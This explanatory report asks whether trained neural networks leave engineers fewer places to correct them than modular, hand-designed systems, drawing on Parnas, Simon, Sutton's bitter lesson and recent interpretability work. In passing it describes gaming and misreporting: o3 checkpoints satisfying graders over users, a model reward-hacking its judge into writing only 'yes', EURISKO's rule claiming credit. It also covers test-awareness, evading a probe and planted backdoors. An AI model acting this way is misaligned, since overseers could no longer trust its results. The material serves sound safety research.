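# Whether general-purpose neural networks create different alignment problems than modular, hand-structured systems

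## What modules, trained networks and intervention points are

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Part of the difficulty may depend on how the system was made. In a hand-structured system, engineers decide in advance what each part does, so that one part reads the input, another plans and another checks the plan. Today's strongest systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are general-purpose networks. These are large neural networks with a generic architecture, and any division of labour inside them comes from training. A common reason for expecting such networks to stay ahead is Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the 2019 claim that general methods which use growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge. The safety question is whether these networks leave engineers with fewer intervention points, which are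 places where someone can inspect, change or remove one function of a system.

### Modules and near-decomposability

A module is a part of a system that does one job and affects the rest only through a defined interface, which consists of the requests other parts can make of it and the answers it returns. Programmers use the word in this sense. They were already dividing their work into modules when the computer scientist David Parnas published *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), which asked how they should choose the divisions. AI researchers often use the word more loosely, and *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) says the field has no good definition of a neural module.

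Parnas's example is a small program that takes a set of lines, forms every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. One design has a separate module for each step: input, rotation, sorting and output. All of these modules use the same table in memory, which packs four characters into each cell. If a programmer changes the packing, every module has to change. In the other design, a single module handles storage. The other modules get characters only by calling it, for example to fetch the third character of the second word of line nine, so a change of packing affects only the storage module. Parnas called this principle information hiding, and treated a module as a "responsibility assignment" rather than a stretch of code.

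The two designs could even yield the same running program. Parnas pointed out that they would then differ only in the representations people use to change, document and understand it. This matters for neural networks because a trained network exists only in its running form, with no source text in which somebody recorded what each part is responsible for.

Systems that nobody designed can still have something like modules. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and poor insulation between the cubicles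 inside each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after several hours the cubicles within each room have about the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After that, one thermometer per room is enough to describe temperatures throughout the building. After several days the whole building is at an almost uniform temperature. In a table of heat flows between all pairs of cubicles, the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, one per room, and the numbers outside the blocks are close to zero.

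Simon also warned that complex systems without such a structure may "escape our observation and our understanding", because analysing them would mean tracking more interactions than anyone can remember or compute.

### A dosing program and a dosing network

Suppose a hospital wants software that proposes doses of one drug. In the hand-structured version, a record reader extracts the patient's weight and kidney function from their file. A dose calculator multiplies the weight by 10 milligrams per kilogram and halves the result if the kidneys are weak. A hard limit then reduces any dose above 500 milligrams to 500. For a 70-kilogram patient with healthy kidneys, the calculator returns 700 milligrams and the program proposes 500. The interface between the reader and the calculator carries only weight and kidney function, so nothing else in the file can affect the dose.

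The alternative is to train a network on the hospital's past prescriptions. A neural network, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, passes data through layers of simple connected units called neurons, and each connection has an adjustable strength, its weight. The weights and the other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, written together as θ. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. Here the loss L(θ) could be the squared difference between the network's dose and the dose the doctor prescribed, averaged over all the records. Gradient descent then works out, for every parameter, in which direction a small change would lower the loss, and moves all of them a little that way:

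θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes and η is the size of the step. The computer repeats this a great many times. At no point does the procedure assign a job to a part.

Modules might form in a trained network even if nobody designs them. Simon argued that complex things evolve faster when they go through stable intermediate forms. He imagined two makers of thousand-part watches whose customers keep interrupting them. One builds the watch from ten-part subassemblies that hold together. The other builds each watch in one go, and it falls apart if he puts it down unfinished. If the chance of interruption is one in a hundred at each part, the second maker takes about four thousand times as long per watch. This argument may not apply to gradient descent, which adjusts all the parts at once and has no partial assembly that could fall apart. We therefore have to examine trained networks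 to find out whether modules form in them.

Language models learn in the same way but with a different loss. They process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. This first stage of training, called pre-training, uses enormous amounts of text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 17 trillion tokens.

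Most such models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running state for each token, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through alternating attention and feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. Each layer computes a result from the running state and adds it back, so x becomes x + layer(x). Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) named this shared state the "residual stream". Any layer can use what any earlier layer added to it. This resembles Parnas's step-by-step design, in which every module worked on one common table, except that no programmer chose the format of the residual stream.

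Developers then train the network further. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images for a medical model. Reinforcement learning rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that training often continues after release, as developers fine-tune a model to keep it current.

### Guaranteeing a maximum dose

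Suppose the hospital demands a guarantee that no patient receives more than 500 milligrams. In the hand-structured program, the engineer makes the last step min(dose, 500), which returns the smaller of the two numbers. With the network, the engineer adds one line of ordinary code that applies the same step to the network's output. The guarantee covers every possible record, even if nobody understands how the network arrived at its answer. Commercial systems already contain similar components. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from the system that developers build around it, which may include a filter that detects and blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Harmful text is much harder to define than a 500-milligram limit, and there is no proof that a filter will catch all of it.

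If the maximum dose varies with the patient, such as 250 milligrams for people with weak kidneys, the line that enforces the limit needs the patient's kidney function. The hand-structured program already has a record reader that supplies it, but the engineer has to add one alongside the network. In both designs, the guarantee holds only if the reader reports kidney function correctly.

The designs differ when the unwanted behaviour cannot be written as a limit on outputs. Suppose doctors used to give lower doses to patients of one insurer, and the hospital wants this to stop. Each of those doses is between 0 and 500 milligrams, and checking any one dose would not reveal a fault. The fault is in how the doses compare, because two patients who are alike in weight and kidney function should get the same dose whoever insures them.

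In the hand-structured program, the engineer can inspect the interface between reader and calculator and see that only weight and kidney function pass through it, so the calculator cannot use anything else in the record. The network takes in the whole record. The engineer can blank out the insurer's name, but the patient's address or the layout of a form may carry the same information, and using any of these clues lowers the network's loss when it is trained on the old prescriptions. Further training on corrected prescriptions may remove the pattern or only weaken it. It may also change other doses, because the same parameters compute all of them. Giving the network only weight and kidney function would restore the guarantee, but it would discard whatever else in the record made a network worth training.

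Many alignment worries involve problems that a filter may miss during a test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves differently in the two settings may produce nothing during the test that a filter would block.

### Four tests for an intervention point

Comparing the designs requires a standard for what counts as a usable place to intervene. The four tests below are this report's own standard, not one the field has agreed on.

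1. An engineer can find the function there.
2. An engineer can change it there without harming other functions.
3. No other part of the system also supplies the function.
4. The function stays there under further training.

In the hand-structured program, the rule that halves the dose for weak kidneys is one line of the calculator, and it stays there until someone edits it. An engineer can find the line by reading the code and change the half to a third without affecting the reader or the limit. The engineer can also search the other modules to check whether someone has written the same reduction again, which happens in old code.

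For the network, each test requires an experiment, usually ablation, in which researchers switch off a group of neurons and observe which abilities get worse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) uses ablation to tell real functional modules from statistical artefacts. If switching off a group impairs the kidney adjustment and nothing else, the group does well on the first two tests. If the adjustment still works, the result is ambiguous, because either the group never made the adjustment or another part of the network also makes it.

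A quicker check uses only the strengths of the connections between neurons. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) defines the isolation of a group of neurons as W_int / (W_int + W_ext), where W_int is the sum of the absolute strengths of the connections inside the group and W_ext is the same sum for connections that cross its border. A group with 90 units of strength inside and 10 across the border scores 0.9. This measure resembles Simon's table of heat flows, and an objection to Simon also applies to it. *Simon on complexity* (2013) describes non-linear causation as a problem for near-decomposability, because a weak link may have a large effect where a small push can tip a part into a different state. Neural networks are non-linear by construction, so a high isolation score is a reason to run the ablation but cannot replace it.

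### Two distinctions, four combinations

The dosing example compares a modular, hand-written program with a network that is neither, which makes it easy to confuse two distinctions: whether people wrote a system's contents or training produced them, and whether the system consists of parts with single jobs and defined interfaces. Systems exist with all four combinations of these properties.

| | Modular | Poorly modular |
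|---|---|---|
| **Hand-written** | The dosing program; Parnas's design with a storage module | Parnas's step-by-step design, in which every module depends on one memory layout |
| **Trained** | Neural Module Networks | The dosing network; a typical large language model |

Neural Module Networks, which Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016, use small networks for separate steps, such as finding an object in a picture, and combine them to suit the question. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) cites them as evidence that explicit separation can make a system easier to interpret. The hospital could similarly train one network to extract weight and kidney function from doctors' notes and another to turn those two values into a dose. Such a system counts as hand-structured because its designers chose the parts, even though they didn't write the contents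 of either network. The two-value interface would still keep the insurer out of the calculation if the engineers train the first network on patients' true weights. If they train both networks together only on the final dose, the value labelled "weight" can end up carrying other information.

Drawing a border inside a network is therefore not enough to make a module. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) states the general point, that architectural separation does not guarantee meaningful functional roles. The most important case is the mixture of experts, a design common among the largest models with published weights. It replaces the feed-forward block of a layer with many parallel sub-networks, the experts, and a router that scores every expert for each token. Only the k experts with the highest scores run. In the notation of *Data Scarcity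 and Model Sparsity* (2026), the output for a token with running state h is

y = Σ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h), summed over the k selected experts,

where Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(h) is the weight that the router gives it. As *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) makes explicit, the experts outside the selection contribute nothing to that token. The attraction is economy. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. The router picks 16 of 896 experts, and two more experts run for every token. Earlier models had smaller pools: *Tying the Loop* (2026) gives 128 experts for Qwen3, 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi K2.

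A mixture-of-experts language model contains sub-networks called "experts". Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, examined six such models on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. For each domain they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most. Individual neurons did specialise, since two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74% of these neurons and samples from different domains shared only 15 to 24%. Some neurons were selected for only one domain, and 13 to 23% of the experts held 66 to 83% of that domain's exclusive neurons. But exclusive neurons made up only 28 to 40% of a domain's set, and the experts that held them also served other domains. Deleting the "medical" experts would therefore probably damage other abilities and leave part of the medical knowledge behind, which fails the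 second and third tests.

Zhou and colleagues' results on the fourth test are more encouraging. They ranked neurons by importance at successive points in training. The ranking kept shifting during pre-training, with median correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 between neighbouring checkpoints. It hardly changed during post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with correlations above 0.99. A function that an engineer locates after pre-training may therefore still be there after fine-tuning, although a neuron can change what it does without changing rank.

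## The argument from the bitter lesson

Engineers who want usable intervention points could write the parts of a system themselves, as in the dosing program. The usual objection is that hand-structured systems will lose to general-purpose networks, so safety measures that depend on designed parts won't apply to the systems that matter most. This objection goes back to a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

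### What Sutton claimed

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation end up far ahead of the alternatives. He attributed this to the falling price of computing. Researchers who treat the available computation as fixed have few ways to improve a program except to build in more human knowledge of the problem. This works for the length of a research project, but over a slightly longer period computers become much more powerful, and methods that can use the extra power overtake those that cannot. Sutton allowed that the two approaches need not conflict in principle, but in practice they compete for researchers' time and loyalty, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

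Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" gives four cases. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the American defence research agency DARPA, entries that used built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more computation. In computer vision, deep neural networks have replaced programs that researchers wrote to look for edges or cylinder-like shapes.

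Sutton's second lesson was that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He argued that designers should therefore stop building in simple accounts of space, objects or other agents, and build in only the methods that can discover such things. The two methods that seemed to him to scale without limit were search and learning.

Sutton did not mention safety in "The Bitter Lesson". All four of his cases compare methods on performance, such as winning games or recognising speech, and nobody in them measured how easily engineers could correct the winning system afterwards.

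### From capability to correction

To get from Sutton's history to a conclusion about alignment takes several more steps:

1. General methods that use growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge.
2. The most capable systems will therefore be general-purpose networks.
3. Such networks have no designed parts.
4. Targeted safety measures need designed parts.
5. The most capable systems will therefore be the hardest to correct.

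The first premise has good historical support if we read it modestly. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that approaches relying on computation have historically beaten approaches relying on human knowledge. Sutton's cases support only the soft reading, since somebody had to invent the search and learning algorithms that used the computation. Sutton agrees, saying in a 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, that AI needs fancy algorithms, provided they scale with computation.

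In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called the bitter lesson an empirical observation about seventy years of history that need not apply to the next seventy. Patel asked him about a future with millions of AI researchers, whose number would grow as fast as computation does. Hand-crafting would then scale too, because designers' working hours would no longer be the bottleneck. Sutton doubted that such researchers would do best by hand-crafting. He pointed to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that improved on its predecessor AlphaGo by dropping human knowledge and learning only from play.

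A system can follow the bitter lesson and still be hand-structured. Sutton's general methods are search and learning, and his first example, the 1997 chess program, used very little learning. People had decided what each of its components did, and it won because it searched so many positions. Connecting the lesson to neural networks requires the further fact that, since about 2012, large trained networks have made the best use of additional computation in one field after another.

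### Whether language models fit the lesson

Sutton has doubts about language models, which seem the obvious example of such a network. He told Patel that they clearly use massive computation, up to the limits of the text on the internet, but that they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, because people wrote the text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, and language models would then be another knowledge-based approach that lost. In the 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, and he put the skilful use of language at about a quarter of intelligence.

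Patel objected that the two approaches can be combined. A language model can supply a sensible starting point, and reinforcement learning can then add experience, as it did for the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that people could have combined human knowledge with scalable methods in every earlier case too, but in practice they became locked into relying on the human knowledge. He also thought mathematics was a special case, because a program can calculate the consequences of a step in a proof but has to learn the consequences of an action in the physical world. Language models have kept improving under the combination Patel described, so Sutton's expectation remains unconfirmed.

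If he is right, the successor may be harder to correct in one respect. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but Oak Lab, the company Sutton founded with his former student Khurram Javed, wants to build systems that never stop learning. Sutton proposes to replace the single step size η of ordinary gradient descent with a separate, learned step size for every weight. Most of these would be tiny, so a new example would change little of what the system had already learned. A second technique, continual backprop, keeps adding units with random weights, because a network gradually loses the variety it started with. The tiny steps would help a function stay where an engineer found it, which is the fourth test for an intervention point. The new units would work against this, because the same function could move to them.

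The successor might be easier to correct in another respect. Sutton told Patel that his preferred agent has four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function that produces a number for how well things are going, a perception component that works out the current situation, and a model that predicts what each action will lead to. Designers choose those four jobs and the agent learns how to do them, much as in the Neural Module Networks mentioned earlier. Sutton evidently sees no conflict between his bitter lesson and a system with named parts. But the parts are so broad that, in a hospital agent built this way, a habit of giving one insurer's patients lower doses could come from any of the four.

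### Human design inside the winning methods

The roboticist Rodney Brooks disputed the third premise within a week of Sutton's essay. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), he argued that people were still part of the design process, but had moved their work to places where it was harder to see.

Brooks's main example is the convolutional network, then the standard design for labelling images. A cat can appear anywhere in a picture, and a network without built-in structure would have to learn to recognise it separately in each part of the picture. In a convolutional network, the designers make the same small filter slide over the whole image, so whatever the filter learns in one position applies in all of them. Brooks estimated that if the network had to learn this for itself, training would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

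Brooks also found human work in the training data. One network built for autonomous driving mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red under different lighting. Engineers could build in a stage that corrects for lighting, or they could collect and label enough pictures for the network to learn the correction. Brooks thought the second option built in human knowledge just as much as the first. He also objected to the amount of computation required. Self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computation, against 20 for a human brain, and the performance of individual chips was improving more slowly than before. Developers have since compensated for the slowdown by using far more chips, so this part of his argument is much weaker now.

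He was right about design, and Sutton had conceded part of the point by listing convolution among the few notions that modern vision networks keep. But convolution is of little use to an engineer who wants to correct a network's behaviour. Its designers decided how the network would treat position, and nobody can work out from that decision which filters recognise stop signs. An engineer can still change the training data, for instance by adding pictures of taped stop signs, but this acts on the whole network at once, and the engineer can't tell in advance what else it will change. The third premise should therefore be that these networks have designed parts, but the parts rarely correspond to a behaviour that anyone wants to correct.

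A reader who commented on Brooks's essay thought both men were right and argued for hybrid systems. The reader recommended building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Convolution does this, because a cat is a cat wherever it appears in the picture. Some constraints will always be too hard to write down and will have to be learned from examples, so the reader expected the best systems always to combine knowledge engineering with brute force.

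The same principle helps to sort safety measures. In the dosing example, the line that reduces any dose above 500 milligrams removes only wrong answers, provided that no patient ever needs more than 500. It does not make dosing less accurate, so the hospital has no competitive reason to drop it. Restricting the network to weight and kidney function also discards useful information, so a rival without the restriction would dose more accurately. The bitter lesson threatens safety measures of this second kind, which rely on too narrow an idea of what matters.

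### Soares's version of the argument

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, makes an argument that does not need the fourth premise. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares (2023) accepts that the field has learned the bitter lesson, but denies that the lesson proves there is nothing to learn about how AI systems solve problems internally. He thinks it suggests that the fastest route to more powerful systems will continue to be one that reveals little about how they work. Without a science of artificial minds, he thinks, the prospects for aligning systems smarter than people are poor. On this view, the problem is that engineers lack understanding, and it would not matter whether they gained it by designing the parts or by finding them later.

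Soares names three obstacles. The first is that research that helps people direct an AI system probably also helps them make it more capable. He expects a full account of a language model's workings to reveal a mess of coincidences and hacks. Untangling the mess would make the system easier to aim, but also faster and more accurate. He guesses that the capability gains would come first, because wasted effort is easier to notice than a misdirected aim, so alignment would always be catching up. The second obstacle is that regulators cannot tell real solutions from fake ones without a mature theory. The third is that a theory tested on weak systems must work the first time on one that could do great damage. Soares compares this to Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions for centuries but would fail an engineer who sent payloads to distant planets at close to the speed of light.

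The reply most relevant to modular design concerns the first obstacle. One reader of Soares's essay distinguished the understanding needed to build a network that generalises in a way that is good for people from the understanding needed to rewrite it as an efficient machine. The first requires an architecture and a training plan that reliably produce certain large-scale properties, while the second requires seeing the individual algorithms and finding better ones. If researchers can develop a theory of the large-scale properties without understanding the individual algorithms, alignment research need not also advance capabilities. Soares's argument requires that they cannot, a conclusion the reader called much too hasty. Nobody has produced such a theory, so for now the disagreement is about what research could find.

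Another reader argued that neural networks are more robust than Soares allows, because when researchers switch off one part of a network, later parts often correct the error without any retraining. But if other parts can supply the same function, that function is harder to remove, and the network fails the third test.

The same reader described a failure that people corrected without locating any part at all. The reader was training a language model by reinforcement learning, with a second model as the judge. The judge read each text and answered questions about it with yes or no. Because it had just read the text, a text that contained the word "yes" made a verdict of "yes" more likely. The model in training first became a little more agreeable, then began every sentence with an affirmation, and ended by writing nothing except "yes". One remedy was to take a weighted average of the network's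 weights before and after this training:

θ_mixed = (1 − λ) θ_before + λ θ_after

with λ between 0 and 1. A smaller λ undoes more of the training. In the reader's experience, averaging removed more of the damage than of the useful learning. It is a blunt tool all the same, because every useful change shrinks along with the harmful ones. The reader also thought it unacceptable for a very powerful system, since someone has to create the misaligned version before repairing it. So the fourth premise is close to true of targeted measures, but engineers have untargeted ones too, and the argument needs a reason why those will not be enough.

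One commenter also suggested pausing a system's training before it reaches human level and using the concepts it has already learned. If the network has formed a good representation of what people want, engineers could make that representation its goal instead of conveying the goal through rewards. This would avoid the need for designed parts, but engineers would have to find the learned representation, and it would have to be accurate.

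In the same discussion, a colleague paraphrases Soares as saying that researchers do have some understanding. He compares them to people who know how a processor carries out instructions and can recognise common patterns in its memory, but have never seen the source code of the program it is running. His example of the missing kind of understanding is Neel Nanda's analysis of a small transformer that does modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Nanda worked out the algorithm the network had learned, and people could have learned it from the network if nobody had known it before.

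### Two conclusions that do not depend on each other

Discussions of the bitter lesson often conflate the claim that competition will eliminate hand-built safety structure with the claim that people cannot understand trained networks.

Nobody designed the parts of the arithmetic network, but a researcher could still read it. If researchers could read large models too, engineers would still have places to intervene even if hand-built structure disappeared from the best systems. The dosing limit, by contrast, is hand-built structure that could remain, since competition gives no reason to drop it and it works even on a network that nobody understands.

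The two claims also need different evidence. Testing the first requires comparing the performance of systems with and without a given piece of structure, while testing the second requires examining trained networks to see how much we can explain. Sutton's historical cases provide only the first kind of evidence. He offered his remark that minds are irredeemably complex as advice to designers about what not to build in, not as evidence for the second claim. Although programmers failed to write down in advance how to see, people may still be able to work out afterwards how a particular network does it.

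### Guiding training by reading what each example teaches

Goodfire, an interpretability research company, is trying to make use of the difference between the two claims. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) describes intentional design, in which engineers leave the architecture general and control what the network learns from each piece of training data.

The essay's toy example is a text that does simple mathematics in the voice of a pirate. A model that trains on many such texts gets better at mathematics and also starts to talk like a pirate. To see both effects in advance, the researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's running state into many separate directions called features. Software can give each feature a short label, such as "pirate speech". Let dᵢ be the direction of feature i, aᵢ(t) its strength at token t, and g(t) the slope of the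 loss with respect to the running state at that token. The score

sᵢ = average over t of aᵢ(t) · (dᵢ · g(t))

then estimates how strongly the text would push feature i up or down during training. In the example, the high scorers include mathematics and pirate talk, and also encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So", which nobody meant to teach.

An engineer could then keep the mathematics and reject the pirate talk. Deleting the pirate directions from the update fails because the training texts still reward pirate talk, so the network finds another way to express it. Goodfire reports that other algorithms avoid this problem, and groups them under the principle of not fighting gradient descent. One of them uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal state, to detect hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with confidence. If engineers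 train a network directly against its own probe, the network may keep hallucinating but change its internal state so that the probe no longer works. Goodfire instead runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model and uses the probe's outputs as rewards. The network in training cannot alter the frozen copy's weights, which makes the probe harder to fool. According to Goodfire, the method still worked after billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

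Goodfire argues that its approach is compatible with the bitter lesson because nobody writes the network by hand or builds in human rules of thumb. The company wants a language model to examine every update and decide, using a written set of principles, what the network should learn from it, so that supervision improves with more computation. This fits Sutton's first lesson well but his second less well, since a label like "pirate speech" is a simple way to think about the contents of a mind. If the labels leave out much of what the features do, the filter will let the network learn unwanted things. Goodfire admits that its current methods mostly shape simple behaviours, and that a feature's meaning can drift during training until its label is out of date.

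If engineers use interpretability tools to train a network, finding no problems with those tools afterwards is weaker evidence that the network is safe. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another, which helps only if the two sets do not share blind spots.

The approach also gives some support to Soares. Goodfire promises that the same technique will give better control over what a model learns and let it learn faster from fewer examples. The faster learning is a gain in capability. It is not yet clear whether that gain will arrive first, as Soares predicted, and the work on hallucinations counts as a gain in both control and capability.

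### Whether safety work can keep pace

If capability grows with computation while safety depends on experts who examine one function at a time, the experts will fall behind. Many researchers therefore want to apply the bitter lesson to safety. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *OpenAI-HuggingFace* that alignment testing must be automated and scale with computation. Interpretability researchers have also automated some of their work, for instance by having language models write descriptions of neurons.

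Others expect diminishing returns from more computation. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) argues that laboratories should not expect ten or a hundred times more computation to bring proportional gains in both fairness and robustness. It recommends new algorithms, such as structured representations, over brute scale. Its argument is about satisfying the varied values of more than about a million people at once, so it has little bearing on how hard it is to remove one unwanted behavior from one model. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* raises a more practical worry, that an AI system that handles 95% of contract reviews brilliantly may still be confidently wrong about a routine clause, and that scaling does not cure this unpredictability. Businesses would have to keep paying for human oversight and for tests specific to their field.

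Measurements of how the work of correction grows with the size of a model are new. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, defines the alignment burden of a risk as the amount of some resource, such as training computation, that a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. The hypothesis is that it follows a power law:

B(N) = a N^α

where N stands for the model's size or capability, and a and α are constants for that risk and method. If α is 0.6, a model ten times as large needs about four times as much correction, so correction takes up a smaller share of a budget that grows with the model. If α is 1, the share stays the same. If α is 1.15, the tenfold larger model needs about fourteen times as much, and the share keeps rising.

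In a reanalysis of public data on text classifiers, the computation needed to bring the success rate of attacks below 10% grew with an exponent of 0.60. Canale then tested Qwen2.5, a family of open models, at sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes the models stated. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it was 0.89, which is too close to 1 to draw a conclusion.

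Whether the strongest systems are the hardest to correct therefore depends on what "hardest" means. For several of these risks, the larger models needed more correction in total but less in proportion to their size. Two of Canale's theoretical results are reasons for caution about still larger models. First, the fastest-growing risk eventually dominates the total, however small it was initially. If two risks start with equal burdens and have exponents of 0.5 and 1.2, a thousandfold increase in size multiplies the first burden by about 32 and the second by about 4,000. Second, for the same reason, measurements on small models tend to underestimate the exponent that will apply to large ones. In the Qwen tests, the slopes did rise towards 1 at the larger sizes. Canale makes no claim about today's frontier models.

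These experiments also compare networks only with other networks, so they can show whether size makes correction harder but not whether a hand-structured system of equal ability would have been easier to correct. One result is relevant to that second question. Canale planted a backdoor in the models, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples were enough to remove the behaviour. General safety training that did not use the trigger left it in place at four of the five model sizes.

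## How each kind of system gets its goals

Canale planted the backdoors, so it was clear what the correction had to remove. When a whole system works towards the wrong goal, engineers first have to find out what that goal is. In some hand-structured systems they can read the goal in the code, but in a trained network they have to infer it.

### A written function and a trained policy

Suppose the hospital builds its dosing program as a planner, which compares possible actions and picks the one with the best score. The score comes from a utility function U that an engineer wrote. If pain relief grows in proportion to the dose d, in milligrams, and side effects grow with its square, the function might be

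U(d) = d − w d² / 1000

where w sets how much side effects count. The planner picks the dose that makes U largest, which is 500/w. With w = 1 it proposes 500 milligrams, and with w = 1.25 it proposes 400.

A network that learns by reinforcement has a policy π_θ instead, which turns an observation straight into an action. Training searches for the parameters θ that earn the highest average reward:

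θ* = argmax over θ of the average of R(x, π_θ(x)) for x in D

Here D is the set of training situations and R is the reward. After training, the hospital runs only the policy with parameters θ*. R remains in the training code, and the network contains no explicit statement of a goal. The network may have learned some trade-off between relief and side effects, but it has no explicit w where someone could look it up.

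U also applies to cases that nobody anticipated, whereas R shaped the network only through the situations in D. Suppose another reward function, R′, gives the same scores as R throughout D. A policy that maximises R′ then does just as well in training, so training scores can't be used to distinguish it from a policy that maximises R. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, and shows that it can leave an agent competent in new situations but pursuing the wrong goal. It also cites a result by Richens and Everitt that an agent can be robustly capable in an environment only if it has learned how causes produce effects there. An agent's skill is therefore better evidence of what it has learned about its environment than of what its goal is.

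### When the written target is wrong

People write both U and R, and they can get either one wrong. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) defines specification gaming as an agent optimising an explicit metric while violating the spirit of the task. This problem is much older than today's neural networks.

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that looked for new concepts and rules of thumb in fields from number theory to chip design. Each rule had a "Worth" between 0 and 1,000, which reflected how useful it had been. One of the first rules the program wrote, H59, soon reached 999, but Lenat could not see what was so good about it. He monitored it closely and found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

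H59, a rule the program wrote, exploited a credit scheme that Lenat had written. He could understand the rule once he had watched it run, but preventing such exploits was harder because EURISKO's rules had full access to its code and could have altered any safeguard. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. A written goal therefore stays as the engineer wrote it only if the other parts of the system cannot rewrite it.

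EURISKO also exploited targets that other people had written. Lenat entered it in a tournament of the war game Traveller, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet under more than a hundred pages of rules. Under one rule, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Its fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, but a new EURISKO fleet won in 1982. Lenat was happy with these loopholes because he wanted to win the game, but a navy that wanted advice on real ships would have considered the same designs a failure.

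*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a trained network, OpenAI's o3 language model. The researchers studied its checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader, the automated process that scores outputs, rewarded even ones. The checkpoint satisfied the grader rather than the user. In another, a model added an irrelevant piece of text-processing code because a hidden grading script checked for it. These transcripts don't show how common the behaviour is, because the researchers picked them by hand.

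The two kinds of system differ more in how engineers repair them than in how they fail. A planner follows a corrected utility function at its next decision, whereas a network trained with a faulty grader keeps what it learned, even after an engineer fixes the grader, until further training changes it.

### When sensible rules interact

Some hand-structured systems have no U to correct. R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation later called XCON, checked customers' computer orders, added missing parts and worked out where the 90 or so components should go. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott (1981) recalled that he had expected to need rules that tested whether each subtask had reached its goal, but the finished program needed none. It applied rules until none fitted the situation, which ended the subtask. Its goal of a working computer existed only as the combined effect of its rules.

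Each rule had a list of conditions and an action that changed a shared store of facts. On every cycle the program found all the rules whose conditions held and applied one of them. If one of these rules had all the conditions of another plus at least one more, the program chose the more specific rule. Engineers could therefore easily add an exception by writing a new rule with the general rule's conditions and one extra. This also let them change when an old rule ran without editing it.

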